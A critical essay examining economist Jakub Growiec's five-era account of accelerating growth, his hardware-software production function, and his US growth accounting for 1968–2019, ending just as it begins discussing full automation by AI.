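# Jakub Growiec on accelerating growth eras and the hardware–software model

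## Five technological revolutions and the eras they opened

Jakub Growiec is a professor of economics at SGH Warsaw School of Economics and an economic adviser at Narodowy Bank Polski, Poland's central bank. He divides human history into five eras, each opened by a technological revolution, and argues that the pace of development rose at least tenfold each time. He presented an early version of this idea in a working paper, *The Digital Era, Viewed From a Perspective of Millennia of Economic Growth* (2018), and the full version in a book, *Accelerating Economic Growth* (2022). Later papers extend the argument to artificial intelligence, including Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka's *Hardware and Software* (2024) and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which he wrote with Klaus Prettner. If he is right, the 2% or 3% annual growth that most people now consider normal belongs to one era and could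 end with it.

### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy that grows 2.7% a year doubles in about 26 years. At 25% a year it doubles in a little over three years, and at 0.07% it takes about a thousand years.

Growth is exponential when the growth rate is constant, so every doubling takes the same time. It is hyperbolic when the rate rises with the size of the economy. In the simplest case, the rate is proportional to size and each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, and the whole infinite series takes 2,000 years. Output in this case is Y = C/(T − t), where t is the date, C is a constant and T is the date at which output reaches infinity. No real economy can follow that curve to the end, so a hyperbola can describe only a limited period of history.

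Growth can also go from very slow to fast in a staircase of exponentials, where it holds steady for a long time, jumps to a much higher rate, and holds steady again. From far enough away, a staircase looks much like a hyperbola, but the cause of the acceleration is different. On a hyperbola, the economy accelerates because it is bigger, typically because more people have more ideas. On a staircase, it accelerates only when people find a new way of doing things, whatever its size. Extending a hyperbola gives a date for the explosion, but a staircase gives no date, and anyone who predicts another step has to explain what will cause it.

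### The revolutions and what drove them

Growiec identifies five technological revolutions, each of which opened an era of faster growth. The dates below come from Growiec (2025), *Sztuczna inteligencja i wzrost gospodarczy w perspektywie technologicznej osobliwości*, a Polish book chapter on AI and growth. He calls them conventional.

| Revolution | Approximate date | Era it opened | What it expanded |
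|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 70,000 years ago | Hunter–gatherer | Information (software) |
| Agricultural | 10,000 years ago | Agricultural | Energy (hardware) |
| Scientific | 1550 | Enlightenment | Information (software) |
| Industrial | 1800 | Industrial | Energy (hardware) |
| Digital | 1980 | Digital | Information (software) |

The last column follows the chapter *Accelerating Growth in the Past* in Growiec (2022). Hardware means everything that performs physical action in production, including human muscle, and software means everything that supplies the instructions, including human thought.

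The alternation is perhaps a little too neat. In 2018 Growiec counted only three eras before the digital one: hunter–gatherer, agricultural and industrial. He added the scientific revolution later. The book's opening chapter, *Introduction* (2022), says history can be "intuitively" organized into five eras, and the number seems best taken as an intuitive grouping.

Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, follows the historian Yuval Noah Harari on the Cognitive Revolution. Before it, whatever an individual learned eventually vanished unless it entered the species' genes. Afterwards, people passed knowledge on to their children, and it could compound. The agricultural and industrial revolutions were breakthroughs in access to energy. The Industrial Revolution also broke the Malthusian pattern, in which better technology increased the population but left the average person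 about as poor as before. Machines with their own engines, which people could accumulate without limit, let output per person rise permanently. In the digital revolution, computers began to take over calculations that people used to do in their heads, much as engines had taken over physical work.

Growiec attributes all this to a single motive, which he calls local control. People try to survive and multiply, so they gather resources, use them efficiently and look for better methods. These aims are close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "instrumental goals", which help with almost any further aim. The word "local" matters because, as Growiec argues in the 2025 chapter, nobody ever chose the path of civilization. It resulted from countless separate decisions, each aimed at a nearby goal and made with only nearby consequences in mind. In an online comment he goes further, writing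 that humanity "probably does not have any superior goal beyond survival and multiplication".

The drive for local control may well explain why people keep striving. But that drive was presumably as strong 40,000 years ago as in 1800, so it can't explain why growth jumped when it did, and that explanation has to come from the technological revolutions.

### What to count

GDP, the value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year, is an awkward measure of growth among hunter–gatherers. Simon Kuznets defined it in 1934 for economies full of factories, and Growiec, in *Beyond GDP*, calls it "deeply anchored in the realities of the industrial era economy". Scholars estimate incomes in ancient or medieval Europe from farm output, because almost everybody farmed. In *The complexity of civilisation is a sign of development*, an interview with Obserwator Finansowy, Growiec says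 the sensible measure of productivity then was yield per hectare. GDP later diverged from farm output, and he expects value to diverge from GDP in the same way.

The book measures development on two levels. The upper level is aggregate human control, roughly the power of people as a whole to reshape their surroundings, which applies to every era. At the lower level, each revolution opens a new dimension of development with its own measure. Growiec names habitat capacity, ecosystem information, population, scientific knowledge, GDP and useful data. Read in order, the last four fit the agricultural, enlightenment, industrial and digital eras, which leaves the first two for the people who lived before farming.

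Growiec gives firm growth rates for the two most recent eras, 2–3% a year for world GDP and 20–30% for digital technology. Elsewhere he gives doubling times of 20–30 years for world GDP, citing Thomas Piketty, and 2–3 years for the world's capacity to store, transmit and process data, citing Martin Hilbert and Priscila López. The two versions don't quite match, since doubling in two to three years takes growth of 26–41% a year, but both show a tenfold gap between the eras.

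For the older eras, Growiec makes only the general claim that each revolution sped up development by at least an order of magnitude. Working backwards from 2–3% a year, this implies growth of at most 0.2–0.3% in the enlightenment era, 0.02–0.03% in the agricultural era and 0.002–0.003% among hunter–gatherers. At the midpoints of those ranges, doubling takes roughly 280, 2,800 and 28,000 years. These figures are derived from his rule, not measured, and each era's figures refer to a different quantity.

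Useful data is the least settled of Growiec's measures. He concedes that counting bits is inadequate, because data is not yet information and people send the same data back and forth. Many digital goods also have no price. For now, raw capacity has to serve as a proxy for useful data. In *Accelerating Growth in the Future* (2022), the book's next chapter, he calls for a global system of data accounts, a digital counterpart to the national accounts behind GDP.

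### Hyperbolas and other staircases

The best-known rival view is that of the economist Michael Kremer, who proposed in a 1993 paper that the growth rate had risen with the size of the world economy since farming began. David Roodman built a more elaborate model on similar lines in 2020. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* shows this pattern in the economic historian Bradford DeLong's estimates of world GDP. Each time the economy doubled, the amount it added per year was multiplied by about 2.8 to 3.4, whereas under exponential growth it would exactly double. If that relation held, an economy growing at 1% a year would become infinite in about 200 years.

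Growiec agrees with the main point of this work. He cites Kremer and Roodman as evidence that growth has tended to rise over hundreds or thousands of years, whereas studies of recent decades mostly find a slowdown. Roodman's curve reaches infinity around 2050, which Growiec rejects because output can't become infinite in finite time, though he thinks growth could accelerate to any finite rate. In his 2023 slides, *Global Growth Perspectives in a World of Digital Innovation and AI*, he lists Roodman under "technological singularity", one of several views that make long-run forecasts differ so widely.

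The economist Robin Hanson's picture is much closer to Growiec's. In *The Growth Groove Game*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a few growth modes, each with a steady doubling time, and three major transitions between them. World product doubled roughly every thousand years before industry and about every fifteen years after it. Each transition took much less time than one doubling at the old rate. Growiec has more transitions than Hanson and changes what he measures at each one, whereas Hanson keeps measuring world product through the transition to industry. The 2024 paper cites Hanson for his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about an intelligence explosion, but doesn't mention the similarity between the two accounts of growth.

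Distinct technological revolutions are compatible with smooth acceleration. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev start from a theory of production revolutions and find that a simple hyperbola describes technological acceleration over the past 40,000 years almost perfectly. They measure the speed of progress with that same theory, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Growiec also cautions that eras overlap and that technologies feed back into older sectors, as when farms acquire machines and factories acquire computers. If a slow-growing farm economy overlaps with a fast-growing industrial one, their combined growth rate rises gradually even when each sector grows at a constant rate.

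### Does the changing yardstick create the acceleration?

Growiec measures growth in the industrial era by GDP and in the digital era by data. Some of the tenfold jump in growth between the two eras, conceivably all of it, could come from this change of measure, because anything new grows fast when it starts from almost nothing.

Growth still accelerates across the older revolutions when the measure is held fixed. In DeLong's series, which uses world GDP throughout, AI Impacts finds growth rates that span five orders of magnitude. Hanson's doubling times fall from a thousand years to fifteen, which implies that growth became about 67 times faster. Growiec places two revolutions in that interval, the scientific and the industrial, so "at least tenfold" each would require a factor of a hundred or more. With numbers this rough, 67 is not far off, but the gap suggests that the tenfold rule is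 a round figure and holds partly because the measure changes.

The digital revolution, the fifth, has so far brought faster growth in data but not in output. World GDP still grows at 2–3% a year, and Growiec notes that growth in total factor productivity (the efficiency with which an economy turns inputs into output) has slowed somewhat since the 1980s.

Growiec replies in *Beyond GDP* that perhaps civilization has not slowed at all, and "GDP per capita has stopped keeping up with it". He offers this only as an intriguing thought, but it has some merit. Forty years of growth at 25% multiply a quantity about 7,500 times, while forty years at 2.5% don't even triple it, and a passing craze does not sustain the faster rate for four decades. But he also told Obserwator Finansowy that GDP largely measures physical activity, and that rapid digital growth might never carry over into it one for one.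 In that case, past eras are a precedent for fast growth in something new, but weak evidence about whether GDP will follow. Measuring aggregate human control before and after 1980 could settle whether civilization has slowed, but Growiec gives growth rates only for GDP and data.

### How much weight the ancient figures can bear

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the premodern data and found very little support for Kremer's hypothesis. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The better-grounded archaeological series are slightly inconsistent with hyperbolic growth, and Kremer's model may not even predict such growth when a key parameter is re-estimated with newer data. Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up in the centuries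 around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long-standing trend.

Growiec also believes in jumps, but his account needs several, and Garfinkel's evidence supports only one. If the premodern growth rates are mostly guesswork, so is the claim that they rose tenfold at particular moments. Growiec does not discuss the quality of Kremer's and Roodman's data in the passage where he cites them.

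The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, agreed that the population figures between AD 1 and 1500 are very noisy. But he argued that a model with three exponentials has more free parameters than a simple hyperbola, so it should fit better, and a good fit is weaker evidence for it. He thought people take the idea of separate exponential eras seriously mainly because of a folk sense that farming and industry were sharp breaks, which he considered no more reliable than the data Garfinkel rejects. This objection is stronger against a model with five eras than against one with three.

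Even if the historical data are bad, arithmetic shows that average growth before farming must have been far slower than Hanson's farming-era pace. At that pace, the population would have doubled sixty times in the 60,000 years before farming, growing by a factor of about a billion billion. The arithmetic doesn't establish exactly how much slower growth was. If it was ten times slower, the population would have doubled six times, enough to turn 100,000 people into about six million. That is believable, but so are somewhat smaller or larger gaps. Nor can we tell from this whether growth sped up quickly or gradually over millennia.

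The records improve after 1500, and Christiano thinks that in this period the case for continuous acceleration is clear and the three exponentials fit terribly. Growiec's extra break at 1550 would improve the fit somewhat, but it adds another date and growth rate chosen with the outcome already known.

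## Hardware and software as the two inputs to production

Growiec uses a production function, the formula with which economists calculate output from inputs, to explain what changes in each new era of growth and why growth then settles at a new pace. The usual inputs are capital, such as machines and buildings, and labor. In *The Hardware-Software Model*, Growiec (2019) replaced them with hardware and software, and his later work on growth builds on that change.

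### The argument from physics

All production involves physical action, which takes energy. A farmer cuts grain, a crane lifts a beam, and even a streamed song reaches its listener through the physical work of servers and loudspeakers. Growiec and colleagues describe production as a local reduction of entropy, meaning that it puts matter into an order that wouldn't arise by chance. Energy alone doesn't create that order, so someone or something must also supply information, in the form of instructions about what to do and how.

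The result is the same whether a person or a crane lifts a beam, and whether a foreman or a program chooses where it goes. People and machines can therefore replace each other as sources of physical action, and also as sources of instructions. But action and instructions can't replace each other, because extra lifting doesn't make up for not knowing where the beam goes, and instructions alone can't lift it.

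The essential inputs are hardware and software, and capital and labor each provide both. A worker contributes muscles and a brain, and a computer is a physical device that runs code. Growiec (2025) writes in *The Hardware-Software Framework* that "it matters whether it's energy or information, not if it's human or machine".

In Growiec's model, hardware and software are both essential, meaning that output is zero if either is missing. He also makes the stronger assumption that they are gross complements. This means that their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is below 1. Adding more of only one input then eventually adds almost nothing to output. Inputs can also be essential when the elasticity is exactly 1, as in the standard Cobb–Douglas function, but in that case enough of one input can make up for almost any shortage of the other.

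The assumption that hardware and software are gross complements needs empirical evidence as well as an argument from physics. The best evidence is probably estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which Growiec and colleagues put at about 0.6. In an industrial economy, machines do most of the physical work and people do all the thinking, so capital and labor roughly correspond to hardware and software. The elasticity could be different in a digital economy.

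### The formula, term by term

Growiec writes output as Y = F(X, S), where X is hardware and S is software. Hardware is the simpler of the two:

X = ζN + K

N is the number of workers, ζ (zeta) is the physical labor each of them supplies, in the same units as capital, and K is physical capital, which includes computers as devices. Software is

S = A(hN + ψχK)

The first term in the bracket stands for human thought: N workers with average skill h. The second stands for digital software, including AI. χ (chi) is the share of physical capital that consists of compute, the programmable hardware on which code runs, so χK is the stock of compute. ψ (psi) is the skill of the algorithms. A is technological knowledge, which Growiec thinks of as a "repository of codes". It multiplies both terms because people and programs can both draw on it. The full formula is

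Y = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK))

Most of these quantities have a ceiling. ζ is limited by the human body, h by mortality and the diminishing returns to education, and ψ by perfect accuracy. χ can't exceed 1, and Growiec expects population to level off. That leaves capital (K) and knowledge (A) without a ceiling, and much of the model follows from where they appear in the equations. Knowledge raises only software, while capital always raises hardware but raises software only if some of it is compute.

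Knowledge also differs from capital because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Doubling the workers and machines doubles output, and doubling knowledge too raises it further. The formula has no term for the number of copies of a program, because copying costs almost nothing and Growiec assumes that software spreads to all available compute. He leaves out copyright and other legal barriers.

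Mechanization replaces ζN with K within hardware, and automation replaces hN with ψχK within software. Growiec (2023), in *Industry 4.0*, gives the excavator as an example of the first and Microsoft Excel as an example of the second. The excavator replaces the man with the shovel and Excel does the clerk's arithmetic, but people still decide where to dig and how to manage the firm's finances, and these people become more productive. Large-scale mechanization began with the Industrial Revolution and large-scale automation with the digital one, though automation had forerunners such as the Jacquard loom of 1804, which wove patterns from punched cards.

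The distinction matters for predicting how AI will affect jobs. When machines took over physical work, people could move into jobs that needed thought. Growiec and colleagues argue that this history is no guide to what people would do if machines took over the thinking as well. They call it "false comfort" to infer from industrialization that AI may also create new jobs as it destroys others.

The plus signs in the formula mean that digital software can substitute for human thought in any task, which is a strong assumption. If a job has two steps and a program can do only the first, the program and the person are complements over the whole job. Growiec and colleagues accept this, and they replace the plus signs with a more flexible formula when they fit the model to past data.

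### How a bottleneck limits output

A bottleneck is the relatively scarce input, whose growth limits the growth of output. To see how tight the limit is, take a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), the form that Growiec and colleagues use:

Y = (0.44·X^θ + 0.56·S^θ)^(1/θ)

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − θ), and θ is negative when the inputs are gross complements. Growiec and colleagues chose a hardware weight of 0.44 and an elasticity of 0.83 to fit US data. In the following illustration, which is not a forecast, hardware, software and output all start at 1, and hardware stays at 1 while software grows.

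| Software multiplied by | Output at elasticity 0.6 | Output at elasticity 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 41 |
| Unlimited | 3.4 | 61 |

As software grows without limit, S^θ approaches zero and output approaches a ceiling of 0.44^(1/θ). With an elasticity of 0.6, that ceiling is about 3.4 times the starting output, and with 0.83 it is about 61 times. If the elasticity were 0.9, the ceiling would be about 1,600 times the starting output, and at 1 there would be no ceiling.

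Knowing that a ceiling exists is of little use unless we also know the elasticity quite precisely. If software increases tenfold, an elasticity of 0.83 rather than 0.6 makes only a modest difference. With the enormous increases that people expect from AI, fixed hardware would stop growth almost at once if the elasticity were 0.6, but would leave room for an economy dozens of times larger if it were 0.83.

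In the same example, hardware starts with 44% of income if each input earns what its last unit adds to output. After a tenfold rise in software, hardware's share rises to 78% at an elasticity of 0.6 and to 55% at 0.83. When inputs are gross complements, the relative price of the scarcer one rises proportionally more than its relative quantity falls, so its share of income rises.

### Three stages, and a hypothetical fourth

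Growiec gets from one stage of economic history to the next by switching on terms in the formula.

Before industry, there were almost no machines and no compute, so Growiec sets χ to zero and K to a small constant that stands for land. Output is then roughly N·F(ζ, Ah). A worker's strength is limited, so output per worker has a ceiling, however much people know. Hardware is the bottleneck, and as knowledge grows, a rising share of income goes to physical workers and landowners. The formula leaves out oxen, watermills and sailing ships, which did plenty of physical work before 1800, so the real ceiling was probably less rigid than the model's.

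The Industrial Revolution allows K to grow. Output becomes F(ζN + K, AhN), and as machines accumulate it approaches F(K, AhN), the textbook model of capital and labor. At first machines replace muscle, so income moves from physical labor to the owners of capital, a trend that Growiec and colleagues see behind Marx's ideas about exploitation. Later, machines become so plentiful that there aren't enough skilled people to direct them. Human cognitive work then becomes the bottleneck, and its share of income rises, along with wages and the returns to education, as happened from the late 19th century through the 20th.

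Unlike in the agricultural era, knowledge can now sustain growth because capital expands to match it. In the long run, capital per worker and output per worker grow at the same rate as A, and income shares stabilize.

With the Digital Revolution, χ rises above zero and the whole formula applies. Software is still the scarce input, but compute grows faster than the workforce, so digital software replaces more and more human thought. Income should therefore move from cognitive workers to the owners of digital software. Where the accounts don't record software income separately, it would show up as profit. Growiec and colleagues link this to the rise in profits and the fall in labor's share of income since the 1980s. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2026) still describes income moving in this direction early in the digital era.

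This account of the present relies on digital software being a substitute for human thought, but when Growiec and colleagues fit the model to US data, they treat the two as gross complements, because many tasks still need a person. In that case, fast growth in digital software moves income towards the people who do the remaining work. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that AI and compute currently act to raise labor's share. The two accounts can't both be right about today, and if the second is right, the fall in labor's share needs another explanation.

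If AI ever took over every essential cognitive task, compute would become the bottleneck, and people would have a strong incentive to find something better. Growiec and colleagues therefore add a hypothetical fourth stage:

X = ζN + K + ωM

M is a new kind of hardware, and a unit of it is ω (omega) times as productive as a unit of K, where ω is much greater than 1. The proposed candidates include quantum computing, nanotechnology and fusion power. M would have to be programmable, because otherwise AI couldn't run on it and would itself become a bottleneck. It's hard to see how fusion power would meet that condition.

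An economy builds its hardware out of its own output, so hardware that yields more output per unit also lets the economy build hardware faster, and growth would speed up permanently. Growiec and colleagues quote Robin Hanson on doubling times of days instead of years. They assume that M arrives and that ω is large, so the formula itself doesn't predict any of this.

### Better machines as more capital

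In the formula, A multiplies only software. Growiec therefore counts a better engine or a faster chip as more capital, not as technical progress in hardware. His reason is again physical. He and his colleagues write of mechanical work that "there can only be more or less of it". In this sense, a truck that carries twice the load in the same time on the same fuel counts as two trucks. A more precise tool or a better production line counts as an improvement in software, because it directs the action better.

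The argument for this comes from thermodynamics. If each unit of hardware could become more productive without limit, machines would get ever more work out of the same energy, which is physically impossible. For computing, Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy requirement. Ideas have no comparable limit, so A can grow forever.

Growiec's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that technical progress raises only software. In *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*, Growiec (2025) finds that if technical progress can raise hardware too, growth becomes explosive in every case with full automation, and in some cases without it. Under his assumption, growth in the digital economy speeds up in steps rather than hyperbolically.

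Thermodynamics rules out endless improvement, but the limit may be too distant to matter. Growiec and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that the energy needed for a given computation has halved every 1.5 years for 60 years, or forty times, which is roughly a trillionfold improvement. They add that physical constraints have already slowed the shrinking of chips, so another forty halvings may never come. Even so, a forecast for the next few decades could reasonably include progress in hardware. In *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI automation on the website of the research group Epoch AI, research directly improves hardware efficiency.

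Counting better machines as more capital also makes the model depend on price indices. Suppose a firm buys one computer a year for $1,000, and each is twice as fast as the last. The firm's spending stays flat, but its measured real investment doubles each year if statisticians record that the price of a given amount of computing has halved. If they miss some of the improvement, measured K is too small and the missing progress shows up in A or in an unexplained residual.

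The theory has a related gap. In the growth equations of *Industry 4.0*, a unit of saved output always adds one unit of capital. But if a better chip counts as more capital, the same savings should add more capital every year. That would speed up growth much as the hardware progress that Growiec rules out would.

### What stays outside the formula

Although the argument begins with energy, the formula has no term for energy, raw materials or data. Growiec and colleagues assume that all three are cheap and abundant enough not to limit production, and they leave other cases to later research. In the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner list energy supply, electricity grids, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturization as possible constraints. They argue that investment can get around some of these, and then assume that none will limit growth.

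Leaving out energy is risky by the model's own logic. If energy is essential and hard to replace, and its supply grows more slowly than compute, then energy is the bottleneck and output won't grow as fast as compute.

The model also takes the technological revolutions as given. Growiec lets K grow from about 1800 and χ from about 1980 because that is when machines and computers spread. The formula can describe what follows a revolution, but it can't explain why one occurred or predict the next. He and his colleagues speculate that a scarcity of one input creates demand for ways to work around the shortage, but this isn't part of the formula. Only two of his five revolutions, the industrial and the digital, appear as changes to the formula.

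Growiec places AI in the second wave of the Digital Revolution, after computers and the Internet, rather than counting it as a sixth revolution. He divides the Industrial Revolution in the same way, with steam driving the first wave, from 1770 to 1840, and electricity and the internal combustion engine driving the second, from 1870 to 1920. AI supplies instructions, as earlier software did, so it raises ψ and adds no new term to the formula. But he doesn't expect its effect to be modest. Electricity was also a second-wave technology, and he thinks general-purpose AI is the only technology in prospect that could automate every essential task.

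## What the growth accounting for the United States shows

Applying Growiec's formula to a real economy requires a number for each term. National statistics record hours, wages and investment, but not how much of a working hour went into physical work and how much into thinking. In their 2024 study, Growiec and colleagues made a first attempt to construct the missing figures for the United States from 1968 to 2019.

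They then used those figures for growth accounting, which splits output growth into the contribution of each input and a residual that the inputs don't explain. An input's contribution is its growth rate multiplied by its share of income. If an input earns 10% of income and grows 5% in a year, it adds half a percentage point to growth.

### Splitting work and capital

To divide work into manual and cognitive, Growiec and colleagues used O*NET, a US database that describes almost 1,000 occupations. They chose seven of its scales as signs of manual work, including repetitive motion, operating vehicles and manual dexterity. An occupation that averages 40 out of 100 on these scales, for example, counts as 40% manual and 60% cognitive. They multiplied these shares by the hours that Americans reported working in each occupation. On this measure, cognitive work rose from about 58% of all work in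 1968 to 64% in 2019.

The true rise in the cognitive share was probably larger. The job descriptions come from a single recent edition of O*NET, so a secretary in 1968 is counted as having the same mix of tasks as a secretary in 2019. The measured share can therefore rise only when people move into different occupations. The scores also measure how important a task is to a job, which may differ from how much time it takes.

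Wages have a similar problem because most jobs mix both kinds of work, and an occupation's wage counts toward the average for each. A surgeon's pay, for example, raises the average for manual work as well as for cognitive work. This helps explain why an hour of cognitive work appears to earn only about 10% more than an hour of manual work.

For capital, they started from official US investment figures. Structures count entirely as hardware, and intellectual property products entirely as digital software. They divided 25 types of equipment between the two categories according to who uses them, counting more of the equipment as hardware when the job is more manual. They call this a "tentative assumption". They calculated capital stocks by adding up past investment and subtracting depreciation, at rates from 2.6% a year for structures to 31.5% for computers. Under this classification, digital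 software made up 43% of the value of all capital in 1968 and 48% in 2019.

### Growth rates and contributions

No statistics exist for technological knowledge, A in the formula. Growiec and colleagues assume that it grew at a constant 1.5% a year and raised human cognitive work and digital software equally. With technological knowledge included, they get the following results.

| Input | Growth per year | Contribution to GDP growth, in percentage points | Share of GDP growth |
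|---|---|---|---|
| Human physical labor | 0.8% | 0.17 | 6.1% |
| Human cognitive work | 2.8% | 1.13 | 41.7% |
| Physical capital | 2.8% | 0.64 | 23.7% |
| Digital software | 4.8% | 0.75 | 27.9% |
| Residual | – | 0.02 | 0.8% |
| GDP | 2.7% | 2.71 | 100% |

The contribution of digital software can be checked by hand. At the sample mean, software of both kinds earns 56% of income, and digital software earns 29% of that. Multiplying 0.56 by 0.29 by 4.8 gives about 0.78 points. The table shows 0.75 instead, probably because the income shares in the full calculation change from year to year.

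Human cognitive work and physical capital grew at the same rate, but cognitive work contributed almost twice as much to growth because its share of income is about 40%, compared with 24% for physical capital.

Software as a whole grew 3.5% a year and hardware 1.8%, so over the 51 years software grew almost sixfold and hardware about two and a half times. Mechanization, measured as the ratio of machines to total hardware, rose by about 60%, and automation, measured as the ratio of digital software to total software, rose by about 88%. The two rose roughly in parallel until the early 2000s, when automation began to rise faster.

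### How much of the growth is assumed

The assumed 1.5% growth in technology accounts for a large part of these results. Manual hours grew 0.8% a year, and the rise in the cognitive share from 58% to 64% means that cognitive hours grew about half a point faster, at 1.3%. The table shows cognitive work growing at 2.8%, and the difference is the assumed 1.5%. Without it, digital software grew about 3.3% a year.

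Technology therefore accounts for 0.56 × 1.5, or about 0.84, of the 2.71 points of growth. Roughly 0.60 of this is counted in the contribution of human cognitive work and 0.24 in that of digital software. Without it, cognitive hours contribute 0.53 points and digital software 0.51, and physical capital, at 0.64, becomes the largest contributor among the inputs that Growiec and colleagues measured.

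They describe the leading contributor as the accumulation of human capital, which usually means education and skill. But their series for cognitive work consists of hours and assumed technology, with no measure of schooling. If Americans became better at thinking because they spent longer in school, the 1.5% has to include that improvement.

The tiny residual is not evidence for the model either, because Growiec and colleagues chose the parameters, including the 1.5%, so that the model would roughly match average GDP growth. Conventional growth accounting leaves technology in the residual, which would be about 0.86 points with the same data and income shares.

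### Where the elasticities come from

The accounting also requires elasticities of substitution. Growiec and colleagues arrive at 0.83 between hardware and software and 0.36 between human cognitive work and digital software, so both pairs are gross complements. Within hardware, they treat muscle and machines as perfect substitutes.

Growiec and colleagues calibrated these numbers by picking values that make the model resemble the data. The model is new, so they had no earlier estimates to draw on. They set seven parameters, aiming to match three averages: GDP growth of 2.7%, a labor share of income of 0.61 and the 10% wage premium for cognitive work. The chosen values give a labor share of 0.60 and a premium of 17%. The economists also ruled out values that would make the labor share or the premium vary implausibly over time.

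Three averages can't determine seven parameters. They mostly constrain the income shares and the rate of technological progress, so the elasticities depend largely on a judgment about how much variation is implausible. Growiec and colleagues give no margin of error for the elasticities.

The figure of 0.36 implies that better programs alone can raise output very little. With these parameters, if digital software grew without limit while hardware and human cognitive work stayed at their sample means, total software would rise by at most 22% and output by about 12%. People remain the bottleneck in the economy that this accounting describes. Growiec says that human cognitive work and digital software are complements only "thus far". His forecast of much faster growth requires that to change, but the US figures show no sign of such a change.

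Digital software contributed most to growth in the 1970s and from the 1990s to the mid-2000s, and less afterwards. Growiec and colleagues speculate that the weaker period may be an interlude before a wave of automation driven by AI. But some of the weakening follows from the low elasticity they chose. At an elasticity of 0.36, an 88% rise in digital software relative to total software cuts its share of software income by about two-thirds, so each further percent of growth in digital software adds much less to GDP.

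### Letting jobs change

Growiec and colleagues ran a second version of the accounting to allow for changes within occupations, such as the difference between a secretary's work in 1968 and today. They used the economist Alexandra Spitz-Oener's data on how tasks changed within West German occupations and assumed that American jobs had changed in the same way. Her data cover only four points in time, so they estimated the other years by linear interpolation and extrapolation. They regard the result as an upper bound on the true change.

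The cognitive share of work now rises by 29 percentage points, compared with 6 in the main version. Digital software's share of capital rises by 34 points instead of 5, because the method classifies equipment by the jobs that use it. The contributions change a good deal:

| Input | Main version | With changing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Human physical labor | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Human cognitive work | 1.13 | 1.14 |
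| Physical capital | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Digital software | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| Residual | 0.02 | 0.06 |

If jobs can change, physical labor's contribution turns negative because the total amount of manual work falls, and digital software overtakes human cognitive work as the largest contributor. The ranking in the main version therefore depends on the assumption that jobs never change. The emphasis also differed in an earlier version of the study, *Hardware and Software over the Course of Long-Run Growth* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2023), whose abstract named digital software as a key contributor and did not mention human capital.

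The first elasticity stays at 0.83 and the second rises only from 0.36 to 0.39. Growiec and colleagues take this as a sign that the calibration is robust. That seems fair for the elasticities, though they chose both sets in the same way. However, the growth rate of technology falls from 1.5% to 0.7% a year. We should expect this if the rate is set to bring growth to 2.7%, because faster growth in the measured inputs leaves less to attribute to technology.

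### What counts as digital software

It is odd that digital software already made up 43% of American capital in 1968, years before the personal computer. Growiec and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that less than 1% of the world's information was digital in the mid-1980s.

The digital software category covers much more than computer programs. In the US national accounts, intellectual property products also include research and development and artistic originals such as films. The 25 types of equipment include furniture and photocopiers, which count partly as digital software if the people who use them do cognitive work.

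Prices suggest the same thing. The average price of this "digital software" was roughly constant over the half-century, while the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year, according to William Nordhaus's estimate for 1940–2014. If the category were mostly computing, its average price should have collapsed.

In another check, Growiec and colleagues classified equipment using only the 100, 200 or 300 most manual and most cognitive jobs. This lowered the estimated stock of digital software but hardly changed its growth rate, except in the noisiest case, with 100 jobs. Growth accounting uses growth rates, so an inflated starting level has little effect on the calculation. The result is still hard to interpret, because the 0.75 points measure the contribution of a mixed category of knowledge-related capital. Computers and their programs could account for much less than that or, if computing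 grew far faster than the rest, for most of it.

The breadth of the category also explains why its growth looks modest. The digital software in this study grew 4.8% a year, less than twice the growth rate of GDP and far below the 20–30% that Growiec gives for digital technology elsewhere. The study therefore does not directly support a tenfold gap between the two eras.

### A different accounting, and the reach of this one

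In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) divided key sectors of the US economy into tasks and found that growth in total factor productivity came mainly from better capital. At the task level, capital's productivity grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labor's. They describe their numbers as preliminary. Growiec and colleagues, by contrast, assume that technology improves people's thinking and digital software at the same rate and doesn't improve hardware.

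Part of this disagreement is a matter of definition, because Growiec counts a better machine as more capital. But the equal rate for people and programs is only an assumption, and Jones and Tonetti's result gives some reason to doubt it.

According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a webinar series at Princeton, Jones and Tonetti attribute around half of past growth to automation. Physical capital and digital software also account for about half of growth in Growiec's main version (1.39 of 2.71 points), but the two shares measure different things. Jones and Tonetti estimate the gain from moving tasks from people to machines, whereas Growiec and colleagues count all growth in the stock of machines and programs, including those that did not replace anyone.

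The study, which Growiec and colleagues published through the Brookings Institution in August 2024, is still a working paper. Neither Growiec's list of works nor EconPapers' *Details about Jakub Growiec* includes a journal version. In slides from May 2025, Growiec presents the same parameters and contributions.

The accounting covers 51 years of one country, starting only 12 years before Growiec's date for the Digital Revolution and ending before the recent advances in AI. It can't show whether growth jumped when earlier eras began. Growiec and colleagues say that longer series, including one for the Industrial Revolution, are needed to establish whether their framework can serve in a theory of growth across all of history. They leave building these series to future work.

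## What full automation by AI would do to growth

Suppose a report takes one hour to draft and one hour to check. If a program can draft it instantly but only a person can check it, each person can finish twice as many reports as before. A better program or a thousand more computers won't raise that number further. If a program can also check the reports, the number finished depends only on the number of computers.

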